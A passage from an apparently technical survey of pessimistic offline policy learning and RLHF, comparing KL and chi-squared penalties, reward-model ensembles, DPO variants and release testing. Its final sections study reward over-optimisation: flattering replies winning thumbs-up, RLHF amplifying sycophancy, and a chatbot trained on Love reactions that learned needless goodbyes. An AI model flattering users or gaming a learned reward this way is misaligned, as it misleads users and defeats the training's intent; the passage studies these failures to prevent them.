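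Suppose that a response has a reference probability of 0.001 and the reward model wrongly scores it 1, while every other response scores 0.5. The "response" could also be a whole group of texts with the same fault, such as those that end by flattering the user. The KL solution gives it a probability of

0.001 · e^(0.5/β) / ( 0.001 · e^(0.5/β) + 0.999 )

With a penalty of α/2 times the chi-squared divergence, the solution derived earlier for conservative regression gives 0.001 · (1 + (1 − 0.5005)/α), where 0.5005 is the average score under the reference policy.

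| Coefficient | KL penalty | Chi-squared penalty | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12.9% | 0.60% | 0.45% |
| 0.05 | 95.7% | 1.10% | 0.88% |
| 0.025 | over 99.9% | 2.10% | 1.8% |

The reason is the size of the penalty on a policy that always gives the overrated response. The policy's KL divergence is log 1,000, or 6.9, so at β = 0.05 the penalty is 0.35, which is less than the predicted gain of 0.5. Its chi-squared divergence is 999, so the penalty at the same coefficient is 25, which is much more than the predicted gain.

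If the reward model overrated the response and its true reward is 0, the KL policy at 0.05 has an expected reward of 0.02 and the chi-squared policy 0.49. If the reward model was right and the true reward is 1, their expected rewards are 0.98 and 0.51 respectively. In the second case, the stronger chi-squared penalty prevents nearly all of a real improvement, because it is the same whether or not the reward model is right.

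Comparing the penalties at equal coefficients also exaggerates the difference between them. With only two kinds of response, either penalty can produce any policy the other does, using a different coefficient. A chi-squared penalty with a coefficient of 0.0039 gives the overrated response 13%, the same as KL at 0.1. However, the table shows that the KL result is far more sensitive to the coefficient, which matters when nobody knows the size of the errors.

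### Errors with heavy tails

Whether limiting KL divergence can contain the harm from reward errors depends on how common very large errors are. Gao and colleagues work out a mild case in which the predicted reward is the sum of the true reward and independent noise, both normally distributed. If the two have equal variance, the true reward rises on average by half of any increase in the predicted reward, so it never falls. The declines in true reward in their experiments must therefore have another cause.

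A *heavy-tailed* error is one whose extreme values become rare only slowly. Kwa and colleagues have argued that a KL penalty can fail completely in this case, and a short calculation shows how. Suppose that, under the reference policy, the chance of an error above t is 1/t³ for every t above 1, and that the errors have nothing to do with true quality. A new policy copies the reference most of the time, but with a small probability it picks a response whose error is above t:

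| Threshold t | Probability of picking above t | Rise in predicted reward | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | about 15 | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | about 1,500 | 0.03 | 10¹² |

Going further into the tail increases the predicted reward without limit while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero. True reward hardly changes, because the policy nearly always behaves like the reference. A KL penalty therefore doesn't prevent training from increasing predicted reward through errors instead of better quality. If the errors were normally distributed, they could raise the predicted reward by at most about a quarter of a standard deviation at a KL divergence of 0.03.

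Chi-squared divergence limits the damage whenever the errors have a finite variance. Let ε be the standard deviation of the reward model's errors on responses from the reference policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving from π_ref to π can add at most

ε · √χ²(π‖π_ref)

to the average error. Real reward models usually give scores in a limited range, so their errors cannot grow forever. The earlier example of a response with probability 0.001 shows that a bounded error can still be large enough to defeat a KL penalty.

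### Chi-squared preference optimisation

This inequality leads to a guarantee. Suppose π̂ maximises the predicted reward minus (α/2)χ², and let π* be any policy we would like to match. The overestimate of π̂ is at most ε√χ², but π̂ also pays (α/2)χ². Their difference is never above ε²/(2α), however far π̂ has moved. The error and penalty for π* add at most ε√χ*² + (α/2)χ*², where χ*² is its own divergence from the reference. Setting α = ε/√χ*² gives

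V(π*) − V(π̂) ≤ 2ε√χ*²

The guarantee therefore needs only single-policy coverage.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) adds this chi-squared penalty to DPO. DPO compares β log ρ for the two responses, where ρ = π/π_ref, and the paper's method, χPO, compares β(ρ + log ρ). The penalty adds the extra ρ. The logarithm stays because a pure chi-squared penalty can reduce a probability to exactly zero, where DPO's substitution fails. If true rewards span a range R, the best policy under the KL penalty can multiply a response's probability by up to about exp(R/β), while the best policy under χPO's penalty can multiply it by at most about 1 + R/β. For R = 1 and β = 0.05, these limits are about 485 million and 21.

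They illustrate the benefit with four responses. For a log of 100 comparisons, the numbers are:

| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Predicted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rare X | 0.005 | 1 | 0 |
| Rare Y | 0.005 | 0 | 1 |
| Poor | 0.49 | 0 | 0 |

There is a 13% chance that the log contains neither X nor Y. The fit then has no way to tell which one is good, and here it guesses wrong. No method could find X from such a log, but it is reasonable to expect a method to choose the plain response, which earns 0.5. The best coefficient is 0.218 for a KL penalty and 0.255 for a pure chi-squared penalty:

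| Coefficient | True value with KL | True value with chi-squared |
|---|---|---|
| Best for each penalty | 0.418 | 0.490 |
| Half of that | 0.250 | 0.485 |
| A quarter of that | 0.005 | 0.476 |

The reference policy earns 0.255. This comparison is fairer than one with equal coefficients, and the chi-squared penalty still does better. The KL penalty has to be weak enough for the policy to move probability away from the poor response, but the policy then also moves probability to Y.

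The KL policy does approach 0.5 in this example if the log is longer and the coefficient is well chosen. Huang and colleagues give a more elaborate example in which DPO fails at every β.

The guarantee for χPO has the same form as the one above, but it requires that the logged responses come from the reference policy, that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, and that the policy class contain the best penalised policy. The bound also has a factor of e^(2R), which is about 7 for R = 1 and 22,000 for R = 5. Choosing the best β requires knowing how well the log covers π*. Without that knowledge, the bound grows with 1 + χ*² instead of its square root.

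Huang and colleagues tested χPO on Reddit summaries with Pythia, as in the PET experiments, and GPT-4o judged the results against a baseline. They averaged the win rates over three seeds:

| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

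At the standard DPO setting (β = 0.05 and one pass), the difference between χPO and DPO is well within the noise. χPO's advantage is that it is less sensitive to bad settings. It doesn't eliminate over-optimisation, since its win rate also fell, by 8.5 points, after four passes at β = 0.05.

In *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025) prove that with a KL penalty, the number of records needed grows as the log's coverage of the best penalised policy gets worse, whereas with a chi-squared penalty it does not depend on coverage. Their simulations, including one with images of handwritten digits, show the same contrast.

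However, Zhao and colleagues measure loss in the penalised objective, not in reward. Suppose the response with probability 0.001 really has a reward of 1. The best policy under a chi-squared penalty of 0.1 gives that response only 0.6% of the time and has an average reward of 0.503, although always giving it would yield a reward of 1. Learning the best penalised policy takes little data because it hardly differs from the reference, but coverage still matters for achieving the higher reward.

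### Penalising disagreement between reward models

A chi-squared penalty treats all responses with the same reference probability alike, even if the reward estimates are much more certain for some than for others. An ensemble can distinguish between them. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) compares three rules that Coste and colleagues introduced for combining the members' scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance.

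They derive all three from one formula. Let p be a distribution over the possible rewards of a response. An imagined adversary may replace p with a worse distribution Q, but pays β · KL(Q‖p) for doing so. The lowest total it can reach is the *effective reward*:

r̃ = −β log E_p[ exp(−r/β) ]

If p is normal with mean μ and variance s², the average of exp(−r/β) is exp( −μ/β + s²/(2β²) ). Taking the logarithm and multiplying by −β gives

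r̃ = μ − s²/(2β)

This is the variance rule with λ = 1/(2β). The effective reward approaches the mean as β grows and the lowest possible reward as β approaches zero. For an ensemble, the second limit is the minimum rule.

The minus sign comes from the adversary. Hahami and colleagues also give a Bayesian derivation that averages exp(r/β) instead, which leads to μ + s²/(2β) and so favours uncertain responses. For a reward equally likely to be 0 or 1, with β = 0.1, the adversarial formula gives 0.07 and the Bayesian one gives 0.93, which confirms the signs because the mean is 0.5. The earlier Bayesian objection to pessimism applies here too, because the KL-penalised objective is linear in the reward. Averaging it over p therefore replaces the reward with μ and makes no adjustment for variance.

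Small ensembles make the variance rule unreliable. With five members, the typical error in the estimated variance is about 71%. The rule can also give too low an estimate when the scores are far from normally distributed. If eight of ten members score a response 1 and the other two score it 0, then at β = 0.1 the exact formula gives 0.16, while the variance rule gives −0.09, which is below every member's score. For heavy-tailed rewards, Hahami and colleagues suggest using a low quantile. Their work is only theoretical, so it is still unclear whether λ = 1/(2β) works better than a tuned λ.

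### When the members share an error

The earlier example shows how strongly disagreement within the ensemble can affect the policy. Suppose the overrated response has a mean score of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and other responses have a mean of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05. At β = 0.1, the KL-penalised policy gives the overrated response 0.2% of the time with the variance rule, compared with 13% without it. At β = 0.05, the variance penalty doubles and the probability falls below one in a million.

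If the members' reward estimates are as close together for the overrated response as for the others, the penalty lowers every response's reward by the same amount. The probabilities then return to 13% and 96%, their values without the ensemble.

Such agreement is likely when the members learn from the same comparisons or start from the same pretrained model. Suppose each member's error has standard deviation s, and any two members' errors have a correlation of 0.9. The spread between members is then about 0.32s, but the average of ten members is still typically wrong by about 0.954s. A hundred members would reduce this only to about 0.949s.

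Experiments support this concern. Eisenstein and colleagues reported in 2023 that ensembles reduce over-optimisation but that their members can share failures. According to Hahami and colleagues, the same study found that the minimum rule can do worse than the mean when the ensemble is small or its members are correlated. The failure of Fisch and colleagues' ensemble, which used checkpoints from a single training run, is consistent with these findings.

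### Pessimism within the preference fit

Cen and colleagues avoid estimating uncertainty. Their method, value-incentivised preference optimisation or VPO, adds a term to the Bradley–Terry loss:

loss on the comparisons + α · J*(r)

J*(r) is the highest KL-penalised value that any policy could reach if r were the true reward. Among reward models that fit the comparisons about equally well, penalising J*(r) favours the one for which it is lowest. This is another version of the game between a policy and a worst-case reward model.

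Comparisons determine rewards only up to an added constant, and adding 5 to every reward adds 5 to J*, so the term is meaningless until that constant is fixed. Cen and colleagues therefore require the average reward to be zero under a chosen *calibration policy*. Then J*(r) equals −β times the calibration policy's average of log(π/π_ref), where π is the best policy for r, and the method becomes DPO plus a term that rewards imitating the calibration policy. If that policy is the distribution of preferred responses in the log, VPO amounts to DPO plus ordinary fine-tuning on those responses.

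VPO and DPO were compared on three language models using ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The log paired each question's correct answer with each of its wrong ones, giving 3,357 pairs in total. DPO's accuracy declined as training continued, while VPO's held steady. This problem is easier than open-ended text because the log includes every possible answer to each training question.

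The theory is also limited. Cen and colleagues prove their bound for rewards that are linear in known features, and one term in the bound depends on how well the log covers the policy that training produces. Huang and colleagues prove that DPO with an added imitation term can still over-optimise unless the policy class is *convex*, meaning that any mixture of two policies in the class is also in it. Language models of a fixed architecture don't satisfy this condition.

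### Preferences that no reward can describe

The Bradley–Terry model implies that if people usually prefer A to B and B to C, they must usually prefer A to C. Real preferences may instead form a cycle, with C usually preferred to A, especially when they combine the views of different people. One can instead learn a preference function p(y₁,y₂), the probability that y₁ is preferred to y₂, and look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time.

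Pessimism is harder to achieve in this setting, because a response that wins every recorded comparison may still lose to one that is not in the log. Huang and colleagues construct two problems that cannot be distinguished using logged data, even though the log covers an unbeatable policy well in each. However long the log is, any method will learn a policy that, in at least one of the two problems, the strongest opponent beats at least 53% of the time on average.

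Gupta, Fisch and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism*, respond by narrowing the goal to finding a policy that does well against every competing policy restricted to responses the log could contain. A competing policy can then no longer win with a response for which there is no information.

The P3O algorithm trains two models against each other. The policy takes gradient steps to win more comparisons, and the preference model takes gradient steps to make the policy's current responses lose while still fitting the recorded preferences. A simpler version, PRPO, uses a Bradley–Terry reward instead of the preference function. PRPO is therefore similar to PET, but its reward model keeps changing as the policy trains.

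On summarisation and helpful-assistant tasks, with Gemini 1.5 Flash as the judge, P3O and PRPO improved quickly and their quality did not decline with further training. DPO and REINFORCE needed a strong KL penalty to avoid over-optimisation, and even their best tuned versions reached lower quality. Nash-EMA, which uses a preference model without pessimism, matched P3O and PRPO on the assistant task but wrote much longer and more idiosyncratic responses. This suggests that an automatic judge's win rate can miss some over-optimisation, so the results for P3O and PRPO also call for caution. Gupta and colleagues also checked the responses directly and found that P3O and PRPO avoided the faults that REINFORCE and DPO had learned to exploit.

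### An ensemble of policies trained on separate data

The guarantee for χPO requires that the reference policy wrote the logged responses. Many preference datasets break this condition. UltraFeedback, for example, contains responses from a pool of language models, including proprietary ones whose probabilities are unavailable. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, propose a method for this case, called PEPO:

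1. Split the comparisons into L separate subsets of equal size.
2. Train one policy on each subset with a slightly more cautious form of the DPO loss. Each policy is a small set of added weights on a shared language model.
3. Give each response a score equal to the lowest probability that any of the L policies assigns to it, after a correction for each prompt.
4. Sample responses in proportion to these scores.

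Because the subsets do not overlap, a single lucky comparison can distort only one of the L policies, and taking the minimum cancels its effect. The split does not protect against a bias that runs through the whole dataset, such as a general preference for long answers, because every subset will contain it.

Summing the scores of all possible texts is infeasible, so PEPO draws a response from one member and accepts it with probability equal to the response's score divided by the probability that member gave it. If it rejects the response, it draws another. This takes longer when the members disagree. A faster approximation applies the minimum to each token in turn.

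Barla and colleagues prove that PEPO needs only single-policy coverage and no knowledge of who wrote the responses. The proof covers a finite set of prompts and responses with no generalisation between them, and the bound grows with the number of responses. It also requires more ensemble members than the experiments used. Even for one prompt with ten responses, a 95% guarantee requires 27 members, but the main experiments worked best with two or three.

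With the faster approximation, the win rates against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2, a set of general instructions, were:

| Model | PEPO | χPO | DPO plus imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

The standard errors are between 1.2 and 1.6 points, so PEPO's lead is fairly clear. But each figure comes from the method's best epoch, which hides any later decline, so the training curves are better evidence about over-optimisation. DPO's win rate rose for a few epochs and then fell sharply on every model, while PEPO's rose and levelled off when it had enough ensemble members. Stopping DPO at its lowest validation loss did not solve the problem, because that checkpoint had a lower win rate than the best one.

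Adding more members eventually made PEPO worse on two 7-billion-parameter models, because each member then had less data. PEPO also takes more compute to run than DPO, since every member must score each response. It produces a sampling procedure instead of a single trained model, so it suits the last stage of training but cannot serve as the starting point for a later stage.

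## Choosing the degree of pessimism and testing the policy

Every pessimistic method has at least one setting that determines its caution, and theory rarely supplies a usable value. The scales run in different directions, and some settings should change as the log grows:

| Setting | More cautious when it is | If the log becomes four times as long |
|---|---|---|
| Margin α in a lower confidence bound | Higher | Keep it, because the margin itself halves |
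| Penalty α in conservative regression | Higher | Halve it |
| Cap M on importance weights | Lower | Double it |
| γ in implicit exploration, λ in logarithmic smoothing | Higher | Halve it |
| KL coefficient β | Higher | Lower it if the reward model has become more accurate |

A sensible sweep starts with no pessimism, then tries a small amount and doubles it until the learned policy hardly differs from the logging policy. For each value, it helps to record the effective sample size and the share of contexts in which the two policies' top choices differ. Choosing among the resulting policies is harder than running the sweep.

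### Twenty candidates of equal value

Suppose that the sweep produces 20 policies, all with a true click rate of 0.35, and that a held-out part of the log estimates each rate with a standard error of 0.02. *Order statistics* describe the ranked values in a sample. For n draws from a standard normal distribution, *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives a formula for the average of the largest:

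n ∫ x · Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ · φ(x) dx

where φ is the normal density and Φ the cumulative distribution. For n = 20 the result is 1.87, so the best estimate averages 0.35 + 1.87 × 0.02 = 0.387. The winner appears to improve the click rate by almost 11%, although every candidate is the same. With 1,000 candidates, the best estimate would average 0.415.

This calculation assumes independent errors. Policies scored on the same records have positively correlated errors, which reduces the effect. If the correlation is 0.8, the best of 20 estimates averages 0.367.

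The candidates here are equally good, so choosing the one with the highest estimate does no harm. When candidates differ, noise can give a worse one the highest estimate. In Smith and Winkler's simulation with three options, the best one had the highest estimate 73% of the time when the true values were one standard error apart, and 92% of the time when they were two apart.

### When tuning makes the policy worse

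Saito and Nomura (2024), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Can Even be Harmful in Off-Policy Learning*, tested this kind of tuning on simulated logs with ten actions, 1,000 training records and 1,000 validation records. Each candidate policy was a softmax of a reward model's predictions. A search algorithm tried 1,000 combinations of temperature, model type and model settings, and kept the policy with the highest IPS estimate on the validation records. The logging policy was the first candidate.

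The validation estimate rose throughout the search with every logging policy. The true value also rose when the logging policy was uniformly random, but it hardly changed when that policy was moderately good. When the logging policy was nearly optimal, the search ended with a policy substantially worse than the one it started from.

Random search found policies about as good as the adaptive algorithm's in the first two cases and better ones in the third. The adaptive algorithm concentrated on settings similar to those that had already scored well, so it tried more of the heavily overestimated ones.

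Saito and Nomura tried two corrections. One scores each candidate by a lower bound, which is its IPS estimate minus a multiple of the standard error. The other mixes each candidate with the logging policy, whose share rises when it significantly outperforms most candidates and falls when it does worse. With the nearly optimal logging policy, the lower bound improved the final true value by 1.6% and mixing improved it by 23.6%. This case favours mixing because staying close to the logging policy is the right choice. With the random logging policy, mixing slowed the search.

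Mixing multiplies both the estimated gain over the logging policy and the standard error of that gain by 1−m. It therefore limits the possible damage but does not make a doubtful gain more certain. Releasing the policy to a share 1−m of users has the same effect on average reward.

### Comparing the remedies

In the example with 20 equal candidates, the reported figure depends on the rule:

| Rule | Average figure reported for the winner |
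|---|---|
| Highest estimate | 0.387 |
| Highest 95% lower bound, computed for each candidate separately | 0.354 |
| Highest lower bound, corrected for 20 candidates | 0.331 |
| Select on half the held-out records, then estimate on the other half | 0.350, with a margin of 0.055 either way |

The uncorrected lower bound is still too high on average, because selection favours both bounds and estimates that are high by chance. If each of 20 bounds has a 5% chance of exceeding the true value and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one does is 64%. Allowing each bound an error rate of only 0.25%, which is 5% divided by 20, brings this chance below 5%.

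Ranking policies by a lower bound gives the same order as ranking them by their estimates if the standard errors are equal. It can change the order when the policies differ in how far they depart from the log. For example, a policy that departs far from the log, with an estimate of 0.370 and a standard error of 0.030, has a 95% lower bound of 0.321. A policy that stays closer to the log, with an estimate of 0.355 and a standard error of 0.005, has a lower bound of 0.347, so it ranks first.

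A separate final test gives an unbiased figure, but it uses up records. This is a good choice for a long log with known propensities. For a shorter log, Sakhi and colleagues give a rule for choosing among m finished policies that needs no tuning: pick the one with the highest logarithmic-smoothing estimate, using

λ = √( 2 log(2m/δ) / n )

For 20 policies, 100,000 records and δ = 0.05, λ is 0.012, which acts like a soft cap of about 86 on weighted rewards. With 1,000 records, the soft cap is about 9. In the three-action log, λ is 0.31 when choosing among the policies that always show A, B or C. Their estimates are 0.090, 0.163 and 0.306 respectively, so the rule picks C.

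Sakhi and colleagues tested this rule in 110 scenarios built from 11 classification datasets. The candidates were the logging policy, an ideal policy and two policies trained on the log. IPS and the self-normalised estimate sometimes selected a policy worse than the logging policy, but a pessimistic bound never did. Logarithmic smoothing found the best policy about as often as the self-normalised estimate. Including the logging policy among the candidates matters because it gives a cautious rule a safe option.

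PAC-Bayes training, described earlier, also avoids the sweep because it fixes λ in advance, but a short log may certify no improvement at all.

In inference-aware optimisation, Bastani and colleagues choose a policy by trading its expected gain against its expected *z-score*, which is the gain divided by its standard error in a later, held-out IPS test. A gain of 0.010 with a standard error of 0.002 has a z-score of 5, while a gain of 0.020 with a standard error of 0.015 has a z-score of 1.3. The approach suits a team that must demonstrate an improvement before it can deploy a policy.

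### From the log to a small release

A cautious test sequence has four steps:

1. Estimate the gain over the logging policy, with an interval, on records that played no part in training or selection.
2. If the interval rules out an unacceptable loss, release the policy to a small random share of users. Assign whole users, so that nobody switches between policies.
3. Compare the rewards of the two groups and measure post-decision disappointment.
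4. If the results are good, widen the release in stages, keeping some users on the old policy for comparison.

For the first step, it is best to estimate the difference directly:

estimated gain = (1/n) Σᵢ (wᵢ − 1) · rᵢ

The three-action log can illustrate the arithmetic, although a real test would use fresh records. The estimated gain from always showing C is −0.008, with a standard error of 0.020. Estimating the two click rates separately and treating their errors as independent would give a standard error of 0.070, because this method ignores the clicks that the two estimates share. The estimated gain from always showing A is 0.137, but its 95% interval runs from −0.83 to 1.10, so the log provides almost no information about this gain.

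This estimate should not come from a reward model, given the false gains in the refugee simulation by Bastani and colleagues. They sent their criticism to the researchers behind two refugee-matching studies, and one team then produced estimates that do not depend on a model of outcomes.

### How many impressions the release needs

Let p₀ and p₁ be the click rates under the old and new policies, Δ the difference between them, and k the number of old-policy impressions for each new-policy one. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level, the new policy needs about

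n₁ = 7.85 · [ p₁(1−p₁) + p₀(1−p₀)/k ] / Δ²

independent impressions, where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². With an old click rate of 0.35, this gives:

| New click rate | Share on the new policy | Impressions on the new policy | Total impressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 50% | 36,000 | 72,000 |
| 0.36 | 5% | 19,000 | 380,000 |
| 0.32 | 5% | 2,000 | 40,000 |

The small release exposes about half as many impressions to the new policy but requires about five times as much traffic overall. The main reason to start small is that serious harm can be detected long before a small gain can be confirmed.

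If each user receives ten impressions, and any two have a correlation of 0.1, all these numbers must be multiplied by 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. Detecting the gain of 0.01 with a 5% share then takes about 36,000 new-policy impressions, or 3,600 users.

Stopping a test at the first significant result reintroduces the optimiser's curse. With ten equally spaced checks at the 5% level, the chance of a false positive is about 19%. A team should therefore fix the number of checks in advance and use a stricter threshold for each.

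### Reading the results

Suppose the model predicted a click rate of 0.387 for the new policy's choices and the actual rate was 0.352, a disappointment of 0.035. Part of this may reflect a general fall in clicks since the service collected the log, which would also appear in the results for the old policy's group. If the model predicted 0.350 for that group and the actual rate was 0.340, the general fall probably accounts for about 0.010 of the disappointment, leaving 0.025.

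The next step is to check which actions account for the remaining disappointment. If it is concentrated in actions with few records, the policy has probably been choosing actions whose rewards were overestimated, and the estimates should be more pessimistic. If it is about the same for every action, the predictions need to be corrected by a constant amount, and more pessimism may not help.

The degree of pessimism should therefore be chosen for the highest average reward, not for zero disappointment. Suppose a model predicts 0.45 for A and 0.40 for C, while their true rates are 0.30 and 0.35. Subtracting 0.15 from both predictions removes the disappointment from showing A, but the service still shows A and gets 0.05 fewer clicks per impression than it would by showing C. The two goals did roughly coincide in the RecoGym sweep in *Pessimistic Decision-Making for Recommender Systems*.

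Measuring errors in both directions can reveal too much caution. *Contextual Preference Distribution Learning* (2026) does this in a simulated driver-assignment task. Its *disappointment* measure counts only late arrivals, while its *surprise* measure also counts early ones. The baseline methods had low disappointment but high surprise. Arrivals were therefore rarely late but often early, which the paper interprets as excessive caution. For clicks, the comparison should average over many impressions, because a single click is always far from its predicted probability. It should also use the plain prediction, because a lower bound should normally fall below the result.

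A policy that barely differs from the old one also suggests too much pessimism. Before reducing the pessimism, one should check how much the policy changes without any. If it still hardly changes, the old policy may already be good, or the reward model may not distinguish between actions.

Small differences are also hard to test. If the policies disagree on 2% of impressions and the new policy raises the click rate on those from 0.35 to 0.40, the overall click rate rises by 0.001. Detecting that gain takes about 3.6 million impressions per group. If the server records what both policies would have shown, the team can compare only the impressions where the policies disagree. The test then takes about 73,000 impressions per group, including those where the policies agree.

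### The average user or the worst-served users

A policy can raise the average reward while making some users worse off. Suppose that new users receive 10% of impressions:

| Policy | Click rate, established users | Click rate, new users | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.360 | 0.260 | 0.350 |
| P | 0.380 | 0.200 | 0.362 |
| Q | 0.365 | 0.270 | 0.356 |

Policy P has the best average outcome, and policy Q has the best outcome for new users. More pessimism about the average would not settle the choice between them, because pessimism guards against errors in the estimates. The differences in outcomes are real and would remain even with an unlimited log.

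Wan, Li and Wu (2026), in *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits*, combine the two kinds of caution. They estimate the whole distribution of rewards under a policy. For each level t, they estimate the share of rewards at or below t by averaging the importance weights over all records, with the weight set to zero for any record whose reward is above t. In contexts where the logging policy could never have taken the new policy's action, the method assumes the worst possible reward.

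From this distribution they compute a *risk measure*, such as the average minus a penalty for variance, and then subtract L · R(π), where R(π) bounds the largest error in the estimated distribution and L is the most the measure can change per unit of that error. The policy with the highest result is at most 2L · R(π*) worse than the best policy π*, provided the error bounds hold for every candidate. As with the ordinary LCB, only the best policy needs good coverage.

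Wan and colleagues prove that the loss shrinks as the log grows, at the same rate as for average reward. However, L can be much larger. For rewards between 0 and 1, L is 1 for the average and 10 for the average of the lowest tenth of rewards. For a single policy whose actions all have a propensity of 0.5, a log of 100,000 records and δ = 0.05, their bound gives a margin of 0.06 for the average and 0.60 for the lowest tenth, and the latter is too wide to be useful. The paper is theoretical, so it is unclear how well a smaller, tuned margin would work.

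The paper's version of *conditional value-at-risk* averages the highest rewards, so protecting badly served users requires the lower-tail version used in this calculation. The lower-tail version still pools all rewards instead of averaging them for each user. When the rewards are clicks, the lowest tenth are all zero unless the click rate exceeds 90%, so every realistic policy gets the same score.

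Ranking users by their own click rates creates another selection effect. If every user has a true click rate of 0.35 and sees ten items, the lowest tenth of users will show an average rate of about 0.10 by chance. A safer approach is to define groups in advance, such as new users or speakers of a less common language, and compute a lower bound for each. The team can then choose the policy whose lowest group bound is highest, or maximise the average subject to a limit on any group's loss. The release test should apply the same limit, though for a group with 10% of the traffic the test will take about ten times as long to reach the same precision as for all users.

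## When user feedback measures the wrong thing

Suppose a chat service's log contains 100,000 flattering replies, of which 40% got a thumbs-up, and 100,000 plain ones, of which 35% did. The standard error of each rate is about 0.0015, so subtracting two standard errors gives lower bounds of about 0.397 and 0.347. A cautious policy therefore chooses flattery, just as a greedy one would. Because the two standard errors are almost equal, the margin would have to exceed 1,200 standard errors before the plain reply had the higher lower bound.

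That is the right choice if the goal is to get thumbs-up. If the goal is to help people, estimates from the log have two kinds of error. *Noise* is the gap between an action's estimated feedback and the average feedback it would get in an unlimited log. *Bias* is the gap between that average and how much the action helps people. A longer log reduces the noise but not the bias.

The proof for choosing by LCB shows this directly. Let s(a) be the average feedback for action a, u(a) its usefulness on the same scale, and e(a) = s(a) − u(a) the excess. With margins b(a), the LCB choice â gets at most 2b(a*) less feedback than any other action a*. Its loss in usefulness therefore satisfies

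u(a*) − u(â) ≤ 2b(a*) + e(â) − e(a*)

More data shrinks only the first term. As with a reward model's errors, the mismatch between feedback and usefulness does harm only when it differs between actions. If plain replies have a usefulness of 0.35 and flattering ones 0.30, choosing flattery loses 0.05 in usefulness, no matter how much feedback is logged.

Pessimism can delay this mistake when the log contains few flattering replies. With only 100 of them and the same 40% rate, their lower bound is about 0.30, so the policy chooses the plain reply. Once the log contains about 340, their lower bound exceeds the plain reply's, and the policy chooses the flattering reply.

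*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical account of training on preferences, likewise treats estimating a reward from noisy comparisons and optimising a misspecified reward as separate problems. The flattery example has the second problem, because thumbs-up is a misspecified reward even though it is estimated very precisely.

### How optimisation enlarges a small bias

*Sycophancy* means agreeing with users even when they are wrong. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse how preference training increases it, using a reward r learned from unlimited comparisons so that sampling noise plays no part. They prove that the KL-penalised policy, which is proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β), produces a larger share of agreeing replies than the reference policy π_ref exactly when the average of exp(r/β) is higher among the reference policy's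 agreeing replies than among its correcting ones.

In the thumbs-up example, suppose the reference policy flatters users by agreeing with a false belief 10% of the time. With rewards of 0.40 for flattering replies and 0.35 for the others, training raises the flattering share to 23% at β = 0.05 and to 94% at β = 0.01. If the reference policy almost never flatters, the share changes little, because there are few such replies to reweight.

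Comparing average rewards can miss the problem. Suppose half of the reference policy's replies correct the user and earn 0.5 each. The other half agree with the user, and 95% of these earn 0.4 while 5% earn 1.0, for an average of 0.43. At β = 1, training lowers the share of agreeing replies slightly, to 48.5%. At β = 0.1, the few high scores dominate and the share rises to 89%. A trial run with a strong KL penalty could therefore look safe even if a final run with a weaker penalty is not. Shapira and colleagues found in experiments that rewards often favoured agreement and that behaviour drifted in every configuration they considered.

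Real feedback shows a similar tendency. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations with the assistant Claude for ones that risked leaving users with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions at odds with their own values. Severe cases of the most common kind, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. Some of the cases where harm had visibly occurred were rated below the baseline, which suggests that later feedback can differ from the first reaction. These are observational data from users who chose to give feedback, so they do not show that the risky behaviour caused the higher ratings.

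### Training on Love reactions

The most detailed production experiment comes from Meta. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user would give a reply from the Meta AI chatbot a heart, called a Love reaction. Only about 0.1% of replies got one. The training set had a million examples, oversampled so that 10% had hearts.

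They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three used the same weights for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3), and differed only in the weight on predicted Love reactions. In a live test, each version answered at least a million prompts:

| | Baseline | Moderate | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on Love reactions | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Rise in predicted reactions | – | 18% | 33% |
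| Rise in actual reactions | – | 9.7% | 28% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

The heavily weighted model began to end conversations unnecessarily. When users typed gibberish, it sometimes said goodbye turn after turn. Both Love-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, because people tended to react at the end of a conversation. Users may have meant the heart for the whole conversation, but the reward model attributed it to the farewell.

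Most of the predicted rise in reactions occurred. The gap between the predicted and actual rises, called post-decision disappointment, was smaller for the heavy version than for the moderate one, though the comparison is rough because the two rises come from different sets of prompts. Post-decision disappointment would therefore have given little warning that the heavy version was worse in other ways.

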